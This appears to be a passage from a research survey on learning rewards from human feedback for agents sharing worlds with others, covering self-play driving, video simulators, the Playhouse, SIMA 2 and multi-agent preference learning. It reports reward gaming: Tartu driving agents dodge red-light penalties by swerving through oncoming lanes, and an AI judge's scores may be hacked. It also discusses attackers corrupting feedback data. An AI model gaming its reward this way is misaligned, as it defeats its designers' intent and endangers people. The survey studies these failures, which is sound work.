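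The reward is written by hand, but its weights for collisions, red lights and staying in lane vary between road users. Each agent is given its own weights but not the others'. Some agents run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. This helps counter the over-polite error, because an agent that cuts in can't rely on the car behind to try to avoid a crash.

Learning to merge took a lot of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After a billion training steps, only the cars on the right got through. After 100 billion, or about 90 million kilometres of driving, all the cars got through reliably.

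The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. It also averaged 17.5 years and over 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. For that test, the researchers set every road user to put safety first and reduced the random disturbances. The simulation result shows that GIGAFLOW can keep simulated traffic running smoothly for a very long time, but it doesn't measure how often the policy would crash among people.

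GIGAFLOW's agents also receive the positions and speeds of other road users as numbers. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any sensors on a real car could supply these. It instead draws the lanes and boxes from the driver's viewpoint, without realistic surfaces, which is fast enough for self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains large numbers of agents from images. It uses DAgger, a form of imitation learning in which the agent drives and an expert policy supplies the action it should have taken.

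### What went wrong in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They used a map with 436 km of lanes and networks a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, so a weaker result was to be expected. Their driving scores were about 30 out of 100 on one standard set of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Their account of the failures is more useful for reward learning than the scores.

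The first agents took sharp bends at physically impossible speeds, so the team added a friction limit that varied between cars. They also made each car respond up to 10% more or less than expected to steering and acceleration, and hid the amount from the policy. Without this variation, the agents made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond less directly to the controls. Training with other agents therefore does not make up for unrealistic motion, since all the copies of the policy had practised with the same wrong physics.

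Some agents also exploited the way the training simulator represented a red light, which was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. They avoided the penalty by driving round the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA penalises and the training simulator doesn't. A person watching a clip would have noticed the detour immediately, but the training didn't use human feedback.

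The team staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, which had to give way. There were no crashes, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way instead. This is the most interesting problem, and counting collisions would miss it. When the team hid the give-way lines, the result changed in only one encounter.

The copies had evidently developed their own convention for who goes first. This works as long as every driver shares it, but a human driver on the main road expects the side-road car to wait. In CARLA, the same agents sometimes met another car head-on while overtaking. Both cars braked, and neither then cleared the road. Sisask and colleagues list overreliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the main failures. Randomised rewards had made the drivers more varied, but evidently not enough to cover how people and other programs drive.

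When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the agent drove across in front of them in 15% of cases and behind them in another 71%. Passing behind avoids a collision, but the pedestrian may not feel that the agent gave way.

### Who caused the crash?

A clip can show that two cars collided without showing whose fault it was. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions that the GIGAFLOW agent had in 44,097 scenarios on Waymax, a benchmark based on recorded traffic. In 55.6% of them, a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) caused a collision the agent couldn't avoid, for example by swerving into it. In 41.7%, the agent was already touching another road user, usually a pedestrian, when the scenario began. The researchers judged their agent to be at fault in the remaining five.

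If a person labelled the agent's driving as bad in every clip with a collision, 182 of the 187 labels would be wrong. A reward model trained on them might lead the agent to avoid pedestrians and busy junctions altogether, since that is where others run into it.

Hand-written rewards also fail to account for who caused a crash. In the Tartu simulator, for example, a colliding agent loses C · (1 + 0.1v), where C is its collision weight and v is its own speed in metres per second. A car that is hit while standing still loses C, and one moving at 10 m/s loses 2C.

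Data from that simulator show how much collisions depend on the other driver. C is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so in about 19% of random pairs, at least one driver has a C below 0.1 and gives little weight to avoiding crashes. These pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. If one driver was careless, the other's care made little difference, which the team attributes to the limits on what one driver can do. Penalising the careful driver may still teach some useful defensive driving.

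Being hit by another road user is still an unsafe state, because the person wants to avoid it whoever is to blame. Fault matters when the learner has to decide which of its actions to change. A reward model that scores states can mark every collision as bad, and the planner can then work out which actions make one likely. A label on a whole clip doesn't show how much of the rating is for the collision and how much is for the learner's actions.

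Clip length also affects the verdict. In the 6-metre merge with a human driver, the crash comes about 1.25 seconds after the agent pulls out. A one-second clip that ends with the impact shows the agent's car driving steadily in its lane until it is hit from behind, and most people would blame the car behind. A clip that starts a second earlier would show the agent cutting in.

One way to assign fault is to rerun the scene with the agent taking a different action. This isn't enough on its own, because waiting would have prevented the crash in both merges, yet the agent wasn't at fault in the 15-metre one. It also matters whether an attentive driver in the other car could have avoided the crash. Such a driver could have done so at 15 metres but not at 6, so the replayed car was at fault in the first case and the agent in the second. Checking this requires a realistic model of the other driver,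 so poor traffic models also make judgements of fault unreliable.

There is little evidence on how people judge such clips. Both teams sorted their own agents' collisions, and developers may be lenient towards their own work. However, Sisask and colleagues did blame their agent. Of 56 failures on Waymax, they attributed 20% to vehicles that appeared in front of or inside the agent's car, and most of the rest to the agent's driving, such as keeping too close to the road edge or leaving too little room when passing. The two people who agreed so well about unsafe clips in the DROPJ study watched a version of Car Racing without other cars, so they did not have to decide which car had hit the other.

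### Rewards learned from people in traffic

The highway experiments by Gong and colleagues, described earlier, come closest to safe reward learning in traffic because people supplied the labels. However, these people judged existing recordings rather than hypothetical clips in which other drivers responded to the agent.

In most driving research, the information about people comes from recordings of their driving. *SPACeR* (2025) trains a large network on human driving and rewards self-play agents for behaviour that this network scores as human-like. It does this because agents that only maximise a reward may become unpredictable to people and unable to coordinate with them safely, as the drivers in Tartu illustrate.

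The human-likeness reward is learned, but it measures how usual a piece of driving is, not whether anyone wants it. A network trained on ordinary traffic may rate speeding as human-like because it is common on many roads, and mark down a necessary swerve around a fallen ladder because it is rare. A person comparing two clips could tell that the speeding is unwanted and the swerve is needed. The human-likeness reward would still be useful for the other cars, which should drive as people do, including their bad habits. The agent's reward could then come from feedback on clips set in that traffic.

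### Video of traffic

People can judge a clip more easily when it looks like a street than when it shows moving boxes, and several companies now generate realistic street video. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general simulator of interactive 3D scenes. It produces matching camera images and lidar (distance measurements by laser). Engineers can change the agent's route, the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. They can also rerun a scene in which the car gave way to test whether it could safely have gone ahead, and such reruns settle questions of fault. The announcement includes many clips, among them an elephant and a tornado, but no error rates.

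The British company Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025. James (2025) reports that it has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and EVMagz reports that Wayve trained it on about ten times as much data. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes direct control over the position, orientation and size of other road users.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes OmniDreams, a video model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. It works with AlpaSim, a program that tracks where all the road users are. AlpaSim sends the video model a simple drawing of the lanes, with boxes for the road users, which the video model turns into camera images. The driving policy responds to the images, AlpaSim moves the boxes, and the cycle repeats. The boxes can follow recorded paths or a separate traffic model, so the video model doesn't control whether the car behind brakes.

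OmniDreams delays other drivers' reactions because it generates its four-camera video in blocks of 16 frames, or 533 milliseconds, and AlpaSim has to fix all movements for the whole block in advance. In the merge, the gap would shrink by 2.7 metres before the other driver could respond to anything new. A person's reaction time is longer than one block, but the agent also has to wait for the next block.

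NVIDIA ran four driving policies on 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with images reconstructed from the original recording. The policies ranked in the same order both times. As with the robot simulators, a correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct accident rates, and here the ranking was checked against another simulator. The test also counted a collision only while the agent was within 4 metres of the path the recorded car had taken. This limit keeps the comparison fair, because the reconstructed images deteriorate further from that path, but it excludes many cases in which the agent does something new and other road users have to react.

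A related test on 574 scenes shows why the traffic model matters. A policy built from OmniDreams had collisions in 4.2% of scenes, including rear collisions in 3.0%. The larger policy it was compared with had collisions in 6.9%, including rear collisions in 5.3%. Cars behind the agent would produce this pattern if they stuck to their recorded paths while the agent drove a little more slowly than the original driver. Without knowing how those cars behaved, it is hard to tell how many of these crashes a human driver would have prevented.

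### Keeping several agents in one world

When several agents share a learned simulator, their views have to agree. Wu and colleagues describe a video as observations of a hidden world state w through a camera setting π. Two players in a multiplayer game, or two cars at a junction, have different cameras but the same w:

x¹ ~ O(· | w, π¹),  x² ~ O(· | w, π²)

A network that predicts each player's video separately can produce two smooth videos that contradict each other. For example, one might show that the first car has passed the junction while the other shows it still waiting. Neither a person who sees only one of the videos nor a reward model that scores one view at a time can detect the contradiction.

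OmniDreams handles a simpler version of the problem. Its four cameras sit on one car, and the network compares their images at every step so that a lorry leaving one view enters the next. The positions of other road users stay consistent mainly because AlpaSim stores them as numbers. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a similar division, with camera and lidar data generated from a compact description of the scene. In principle, a program could draw the view from any car in such a scene, so a person judging a clip could see the crash from both sides.

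The appearance of the scene has no such anchor. NVIDIA measured the distance between the statistics of generated and real video, and found that it grew from 96 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268 in the last five. Wu and colleagues list long-term consistency and rare events among the open problems for video simulators generally.

Collisions are harder still to detect when an object exists only in the images. NVIDIA trained one version of OmniDreams with some of the boxes removed, so that a user can paint an unusual animal into the first frame and the network will generate its motion. The policy may brake for the animal, but because the animal has no box, AlpaSim has no stored position for it and cannot register a collision if the car drives through it.

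## Reward models in a 3D world shared with people

A robot in a home has to work with people who give it instructions, move the same objects and walk through the same rooms, whereas a self-driving car mostly has to keep clear of other road users. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents for this situation in a simulated 3D house, using a reward model learned from more than five million human judgements. Unlike in any of the ReQueST experiments, the reward model learns from scenes in which a person acts. But the team wanted agents that follow instructions well, and didn't study safety.

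The simulated house, called the Playhouse, has several rooms and hundreds of objects, arranged differently each time. Two players share it for five minutes, and both can move around, carry things and chat. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, follows the instructions or answers the questions.

### Marking progress and mistakes

Google DeepMind first recorded pairs of people playing together and trained a network to imitate the solvers. *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) explains that without this step, agents move randomly and speak nonsense, so people can hardly interact with them, let alone judge them.

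People then played as setters with the imitation agent as their solver. In some episodes, a second person watched, took over when the agent was clearly failing, finished the task and handed back control.

Raters later went through recordings and marked moments of progress or error. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, they marked picking up the duck as positive and wandering into another room as negative. They made about 14 marks per episode, or 5.1 million over roughly 365,000 episodes.

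The team chose marks over the usual comparison of two clips because open-ended episodes are hard to compare. One might be about stacking blocks and the other about counting chairs. The marks instead allow a comparison between two moments in the same episode. The reward model gives each moment t a utility U(t), based on everything the solver has seen and heard so far. It then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between two utilities, which is why the team calls the method inter-temporal Bradley–Terry. The penalty for an earlier moment t₁ and a later one t₂ depends on the marks between them:

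| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) |
| Only negative | −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) |
| None | C · (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² |
| Both kinds | The pair is skipped |

As before, σ turns a number into a probability, and C is a weight. If the utility rises from 1 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.47 when the marks in between are positive and 0.97 when they are negative.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

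r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. If the agent picks up the duck and drops it again, and the utility returns to its old value, the agent has gained nothing. This removes the incentive for loops like the ReQueST agent's trick with the apple. The Playhouse reward model also has a memory, which the ReQueST model lacked.

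### Practising with a recording of a person

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice with a partner than people could provide live, so the team mostly replaced the human partner with a recording. The program recreated the starting arrangement of an old episode and replayed the setter's movements and words, while the agent acted freely and the reward model scored it. The agent also kept training on imitation, which helped keep its behaviour close to that of people.

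The recorded setter is a scripted agent and, like replayed traffic, has the weakness that it doesn't react to the agent being tested. It won't answer if that agent asks whether it meant the red ball or the white one, and it won't walk around the agent if the agent stands where the original solver didn't.

The team also tried a more flexible substitute, a network trained to imitate setters. Agents trained with it did as well as those trained with recordings in live sessions with people and on an easier set of scenarios. They did worse on 162 difficult scenarios taken from episodes in which people had tried to challenge the agent. The network may have produced too few of the unusual requests that make those scenarios difficult.

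Reinforcement learning improved the agents. People who gave them live instructions judged 89% of the interactions successful, significantly more than with imitation alone. The Interactive Agents Team reports this as 92% of the human success rate in one passage and 93% in another, which implies that people playing the solver succeeded about 96% of the time. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on people's own requests.

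Google DeepMind reports that its imitation agent succeeded at building towers 28% of the time. People then judged the agent's attempts, and the team used those judgments to train a reward model and then a new agent, which succeeded 57% of the time. A second round, with feedback on the new agent, raised the rate to 72%, above the 61% that people achieved. The two rounds used about 121,000 episodes of tower building, which is a lot of human work for one type of task.

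The second round is necessary because, according to the team, the reward model is useful only for behaviour close to the current policy's. Once training changes the agent's behaviour, people have to judge the new behaviour too. This only takes time in the Playhouse, but a real robot would have to try behaviour nobody had checked in each round. ReQueST avoids this by asking people about hypothetical behaviour.

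### Accidents the marks would miss

The Playhouse experiments show that a reward model can learn from 3D scenes in which another person moves and talks, but they provide little evidence about safety. Raters judged behaviour that had already happened, nothing in the house could hurt anyone, and the team didn't count safety violations. An agent that bumped into its partner on the way to a correct answer would still have counted as successful, unless the partner minded.

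Under their instructions, raters should give the solver a negative mark for one kind of damage, knocking over other objects in the room. But every mark counts equally in training, so breaking a vase would be penalized no more than walking into the wrong room.

A rater could also overlook a danger, since their task is to follow progress towards the instruction. Suppose the agent swings a pan past the setter's head on its way to the right shelf, and the rater marks only the moment it puts the pan down. The penalty for unmarked stretches then trains the reward model to keep the utility flat during the near miss, as if it were harmless.

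If the rater does mark the near miss, the model learns that it was bad, but not how bad. Training skips any pair of moments that spans both the near miss and the correct placement, because the pair has marks of both kinds. The training data therefore doesn't show whether putting the pan away was worth the risk. Yet the agent maximises the total change in utility, so it can accept a near miss whenever the model happens to assign a larger value to finishing the task.

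Raters also saw only the agent's own view. If the agent backed into the setter, the contact would have been out of view for both the rater and the reward model. A safety version of the Playhouse would need cameras that show both bodies, a separate mark for danger, and a rule for weighing danger against progress.

### SIMA 2 and an AI judge

Google DeepMind's later agent SIMA 2 needs much less human judgement. It is built on the company's Gemini model and plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor and 71% for people.

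*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) also tested whether the agent could improve in a new game without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task, the agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. People contributed to the scoring only through a small set of comparisons, which the team used to adjust the scoring model's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences.

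In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played, the agent at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it succeeded on all of them and had a higher average score than experienced players.

The same judge supplied both the training scores and these results, so they can't rule out reward hacking. The judge's errors matter most on tasks the agent rarely completes. If the agent succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the judge passes every success and 5% of the failures, 31% of the "successes" the agent trains on are failures. Some independent evidence does suggest that the improvement was real. After training on tasks that Gemini set, the agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 when people gave it instructions, and built a shelter within an hour.

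None of this tested safety around other agents. ASKA has villagers, but the tasks the team lists are things like gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening menus. The judge's criteria include completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions, so it might even give the agent a lower score for walking round a villager instead of pushing past. The team also measures combat skills, but in those tasks the goal is to attack other creatures.

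Adding harm to the judge's criteria would be easy, but someone would then have to check how many accidents it misses, because the few comparisons used to adjust the judge were about which attempt did the task better.

A more recent experiment shows that completing a task is weak evidence of safety. In October 2026, four agents based on Gemini 4 finished the game Minecraft together in 27 hours. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes how they split up the work, warned each other of threats and recovered the belongings of dead teammates. They also died 605 times, about once every three minutes, but could still finish because dead players come back to life. They had no reward model trained on human feedback about their play, and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* notes that they received text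 instead of images. The run is good evidence that AI agents can cooperate in a shared 3D world, but these agents had little reason to avoid danger.

### Training in generated worlds

The SIMA Team ran the same kind of training in worlds that Genie 3 generated from written descriptions. The agent practised in city scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes. Gemini again supplied the scores, so both the world and the reward came from networks that can make mistakes.

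The tasks mainly involved navigation, which avoids Genie 3's main weakness for the kind of test Leike and Reddy proposed. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) lists accurate simulation of several independent agents in a shared environment as an unsolved problem. According to the paper, the range of actions an agent can perform directly is also limited.

Its successor, Genie 4, came out as a research preview on October 27, 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, and that users can steer simulated people by typing. This could be very useful for safety clips because a designer could type that a child runs in front of the robot. The Veo tests offered no such control over people.

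But the typed instruction doesn't ensure that the child reacts to the robot as a real child would. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* still lists complex interactions between users, several independent agents and their surroundings as a research challenge. It presents training agents like SIMA in these worlds as a future application.

### When the partner is an imitation

Instead of relying on a video generator, a designer can train a separate network to imitate recordings of people and let it control the partner. The network is reliable only in situations similar to those in the recordings. If it has a 1% chance at each step of doing something no person would do, its chance of getting through 100 steps without such a move is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The first odd move may put it in a situation that is rare in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. The learning agent can cause the same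 problem by behaving in ways that the people in the recordings never had to respond to.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) measured how much an imperfect imitation of a person helps. They used a simplified, two-dimensional version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and serve soup in a cramped kitchen. For each of five kitchens, they collected about 16 games between people, split them in half and trained an imitation on each half. They then trained an agent with one imitation as its partner and used the other in place of a person in tests.

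Agents that had practised only with other AI agents were excellent together but did badly with the stand-in. The agent trained with the imitation did much better. In three of the five kitchens used in a study with 60 people, it beat the agents trained without human data, and in the other two it roughly matched the best of them. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the researchers suspect this is partly because real people adapt to a difficult partner.

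Even a crude imitation is therefore better than none for training a policy. The results were less encouraging for a planner, which is what ReQueST uses. In the two kitchens where planning was feasible, Carroll and colleagues gave a planner one imitation to predict its partner's moves, then paired it with the other imitation. The planner got stuck in loops and could do much worse than one that assumed an ideal partner. It did well when it had the correct model of its partner. The two imitations came from the same kind of data, so a planner can fail even when its model of people is wrong only in ways that another small sample would reveal.

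Part of the trouble may be that the researchers made the imitations deterministic to keep the computation manageable. If a planner wrongly expects its partner to move away, and both cooks repeat the same choices in the same situation, they can block each other forever. A partner model that gives probabilities for several moves should help, but the planner would then have to simulate more possible futures.

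The people in the study also helped to avoid collisions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data usually kept going one way round, bumping into people until the people gave way. Even the agent trained with the imitation kept to the shorter route when it was carrying a plate and a person was in its path. The score counted only soup, so collisions lowered it only if they slowed the team down. A reward model trained in such a kitchen would need feedback on the collisions themselves, or it might favour an agent that relies on people to move out of its way.

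Later work has started to measure this. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counts collisions between the agent and a person in Overcooked per soup delivered. In games with 40 people, agents trained with varied, imperfect partners had fewer conflicts over space and coordinated more smoothly. These collisions are harmless, but counting them comes closer to measuring safety than anything in the Playhouse or SIMA 2 experiments.

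Another approach lets the agent work out what kind of partner it has. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested such an agent with 119 people. It achieved higher team scores than two earlier methods, and people trusted it more than they trusted one of those methods. Trust also has a drawback for safety, because people who trust a robot may stand closer to it or watch it less carefully.

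Tests also need different kinds of partners, because success with one kind may not reveal failure with another. In a small simulated test in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), policies trained by reinforcement learning completed the task together in all ten episodes. When one of them was paired with a planner based on a language model, the pair failed all ten. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

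Carroll and colleagues suggest regularly updating the model that imitates people with new games between people and the current agent. This would show how people respond to the agent's new habits, including how they learn to avoid it. Collecting this data is harmless in a game, but with a real robot, people would have to share a room with a half-trained agent.

To make clips for reward learning, a designer could replace the imitation with a real person who plays the partner inside the simulator, as people did in the Playhouse. That person could step aside, hesitate or lose patience, and someone else could judge the result. This would give the reward model believable examples of danger without risking an injury. But after deployment, the planner would still need a model of people, because it has to predict those in front of it many times a minute.

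## Learning several agents' rewards from preferences

The people in the Playhouse and in Overcooked wanted the same thing as their AI partner. Two drivers who want the same gap in traffic have conflicting goals, and each may change tactics after learning what the other tends to do. A learner then can't simply look for the best policy, because the best policy depends on what the other agents do, and that keeps changing. Game theorists look instead for a combination of policies in which no agent would do better by changing only its own. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked what preference data a learner needs to find such a combination. They found that recordings of everyone behaving well are not enough, which is a problem for safety.

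### Games and equilibria

A Markov game is the multi-agent version of the usual setup in reinforcement learning. At each step, every agent sees the state s, and they all choose their actions at once. The joint action a = (a₁, …, a_m) determines how likely each next state is, and each agent i receives its own reward r_i(s, a). Write π_i for agent i's policy, π_−i for the policies of all the others, and V_i for the total reward agent i can expect. The policies π* form a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i′,

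V_i(π_i*, π_−i*) ≥ V_i(π_i′, π_−i*)

In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left.

The Nash gap measures how far a combination of policies is from an equilibrium. It is the sum of the most each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. The gap is zero at an equilibrium. If two drivers could each gain at most 1 by switching alone, the gap is 2.

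Each agent has its own reward, so every pair of clips must have a separate label for each agent. Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent's labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that agent's reward.

### Two games with the same data

Suppose two players each choose A or B once. The table gives the first player's reward, then the second's.

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
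|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 2, 2 | 0, x |
| First player chooses B | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

The data contains only (A, A) and (B, B), and both players usually prefer (A, A). The data leaves out x, the reward for switching to B while the other player stays with A.

If x is 0, neither player gains by switching alone from (A, A), so it is an equilibrium. If x is 3, each player gains 1 by switching alone, so the Nash gap is 2 and (A, A) is not an equilibrium. None of the recorded clips depends on x, so the labels have the same probabilities in both games, and collecting more labels would not help tell the games apart. If x is 3, a learner that settles on A will get 0 once the other player discovers B.

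With these payoffs, a cautious learner could choose (B, B), which is an equilibrium in both games. Zhang and colleagues give an example with no such safe choice. One player tries to raise a number between 0 and 1 and the other tries to lower it. The data contains two outcomes, both worth 0.5, so each label is equally likely to favor either one. The first outcome is the equilibrium in one version of the game, and the second is the equilibrium in another. Whatever policies the learner picks, its Nash gaps in the two versions add up to 1, so it is at least 0.5 away from an equilibrium in one of them.

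The data in that example contains the equilibrium, which would be enough for a single agent, because it could assume the worst about anything it has no data on and stick to the best behaviour it has seen. In a game, an agent can avoid unrecorded moves this way, but it can't stop other agents from making them.

### What the data has to contain

Zhang and colleagues prove that a condition they call unilateral coverage is sufficient. The data must cover an equilibrium and everything that any one agent could do while the others keep to their equilibrium policies, but it doesn't have to cover two agents deviating at once. If five agents each choose one of ten actions, the data must cover only 46 of the 100,000 combinations, which are the equilibrium and the 45 that differ from it in one agent's action.

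Their proof uses an algorithm that considers every combination of policies. For each agent, it makes an optimistic estimate of what the agent could get by deviating and a pessimistic estimate of what it gets under that combination. The sum of the differences is very likely at least as large as the true Nash gap, and the algorithm picks the combination with the smallest sum. If the data covers an equilibrium and all deviations from it, both estimates are accurate there and the sum is close to zero. The combination the algorithm picks has a sum at least as small, so it must also be close to an equilibrium.

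In the table, an optimistic learner that has never seen anyone switch alone must allow that x could be 3, so (A, A) looks unstable. One good set of recordings in which x is 0 is enough to show that (A, A) is stable.

The algorithm is far too slow to run on real problems. In practice, a designer who doesn't yet know the equilibrium also doesn't know which 46 combinations to record.

### Adding a rookie to the team

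For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method that learns a reward model for each agent from preferences, then trains the policies on existing recordings. They tested it on four small games. In Spread, a group of agents has to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Tag, predators chase a prey. In Reference, two agents each know only the other's target and have to communicate. The fourth game is a version of Overcooked with two cooks on a grid.

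They trained expert agents and saved half-trained copies, called rookies. They then mixed recordings of experts, rookies, agents acting at random, and teams in which one rookie plays with experts. These mixed teams provide the unilateral deviations. They kept the total number of recordings in each game the same. Higher returns are better.

| Share of experts : mixed teams : rookies : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
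|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

In Overcooked, replacing a third of the expert recordings with recordings of mixed teams raised the return from 35 to 222, and from 50 to 215 with a different learning algorithm. In Reference, random recordings were enough, and in Spread the mixture made no difference. In Tag, the share of expert recordings mattered more than variety.

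These experiments are a weak test of the theory, though. The learning agents in each game share a goal, since Zhang and colleagues fixed the prey's policy in Tag and trained only the predators. They also measured returns rather than the Nash gap. A simpler possible explanation for the Overcooked result is that two expert clips look much alike, so comparing them teaches a reward model very little. The same problem would arise with a single agent. A half-trained teammate also shows only some of the deviations that the theorem requires.

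The method also scaled poorly. In Spread, it beat random play easily with four agents, but with seven agents random play scored higher.

### Smoothing rewards over time

A preference between two whole episodes depends only on their total rewards, so it doesn't show when an agent earned them. A reward model can put the whole reward on the last step. It can also learn to recognise experts by some irrelevant habit at the start of an episode. To discourage this, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for sudden changes in predicted reward:

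penalty = α · Σ_h (r̂_h − r̂_{h+1})² / Var(r̂)

Here r̂_h is the predicted reward at step h, Var(r̂) is the variance of the predictions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Smoothing improved the return from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference and from −22.2 to −20.8 in Spread. It made almost no difference in Overcooked, and in Tag the return was slightly higher without it (30.8 compared with 28.9). The Tag result makes sense because predators earn a reward only at the moment they catch the prey.

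A crash is just as sudden. Suppose the true reward is −10 in the step where two cars collide and 0 everywhere else. The squared changes in reward between steps add up to 200. If the model predicts −2 in each of five steps around the crash, the total reward is still −10, so it explains preferences between whole clips equally well, but the squared changes add up to only 8. Smoothing therefore favours the blurred version. This may be useful before the crash, where it penalises the approach to danger, but it also penalises the agent for steps after the crash in which it may have been doing the right thing.

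Good returns also don't show that the learned rewards come at the right moments. In Overcooked with the most varied data, the mean squared error between predicted and true rewards, both standardised, was 2.04. An error of 2 means no correlation, yet the agents trained on those predictions had a return of 239. Zhang and colleagues point out that rewarding the cooks for cooking a dish gives nearly the same totals as rewarding them for serving it, although the two rewards never come at the same moment. This mistiming is harmless in Overcooked, but a planner that has to avoid accidents needs a reward that marks the dangerous moments.

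### Staying close to the recordings

Zhang and colleagues' other technique keeps the agents away from actions that the data doesn't cover. They train a network to imitate the recordings and use its estimate π_b of how likely each joint action is. The policies then maximise the total of

r̂ + β log π_b(a | s)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for unusual actions. It made the biggest difference in Overcooked and Tag. In Overcooked, the return was 0 without it, 150 with β = 1 and 239 with β = 10. In Tag, it rose from 4 to 11 and then to 29. In Spread, its effect was about the same size as that of smoothing, and in Reference it was smaller.

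Raising β to 100 did no serious harm in any game. The researchers cap the penalty at −10, so at β = 100 every joint action with an estimated probability below about 90% gets the full penalty. The agents then probably do little more than copy the most common behaviour in the recordings, so their high returns are weak evidence that the reward model learned what people would want.

Like the human-likeness reward in SPACeR, the penalty depends on how common an action is, not on how harmful it is. With β = 1, an action that makes up 1% of the recordings in a given situation gets a penalty of 4.6, while one that makes up 25% gets only 1.4. If designers add many recordings of a driver who doesn't brake so that the data cover that deviation, they also lower the penalty for not braking, and the reward model then has to provide all of the deterrence.

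### When some of the feedback is wrong

A program generated the preferences in these experiments by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the true returns. Its answers were sometimes inconsistent, as people's are, but never systematically wrong. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies a much harsher version of the problem that honest mistakes cause, in which an attacker who can see the whole dataset changes up to a fraction ε of the samples, both clips and labels.

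They assume that the unaltered labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that rewards and next-state probabilities are linear functions of a known list of features. The second assumption is strong for a scene that an agent sees through a camera.

Their method first fits each agent's reward with a procedure that limits the influence of samples inconsistent with the rest, then looks for policies with a small estimated Nash gap. The harm bad samples can do depends on coverage. If the data covers every direction in the feature space, the guaranteed bound on the Nash gap grows almost in proportion to ε, so reducing the bad samples from 4% to 1% cuts the part of the bound due to bad samples to about a quarter. With unilateral coverage alone, the bound grows with the square root of ε, and the same reduction only halves that part.

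The theorems are stated for any ε below one half, but the result for full coverage also requires the coverage of the least-covered direction to be at least five times ε. If that coverage is 0.05, at most 1% of the samples can be bad. The limit contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

For unilateral coverage, the limit on the Nash gap is often larger than the largest gap that is possible at all, and then it guarantees nothing. Even with ideal coverage and unlimited data, and with the constants that the formula leaves out set to 1, it is informative only if

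ε < 1 / (H³ · √d)

where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of features. With a single feature and ten steps, that is one bad sample in 1,000. With 100 steps, it is one in a million.

These are worst-case figures, and a real system might tolerate far more, as DROPJ did with wrong answers about unsafe clips. Nika and colleagues ran no experiments, so the practical limit for their method is unknown.

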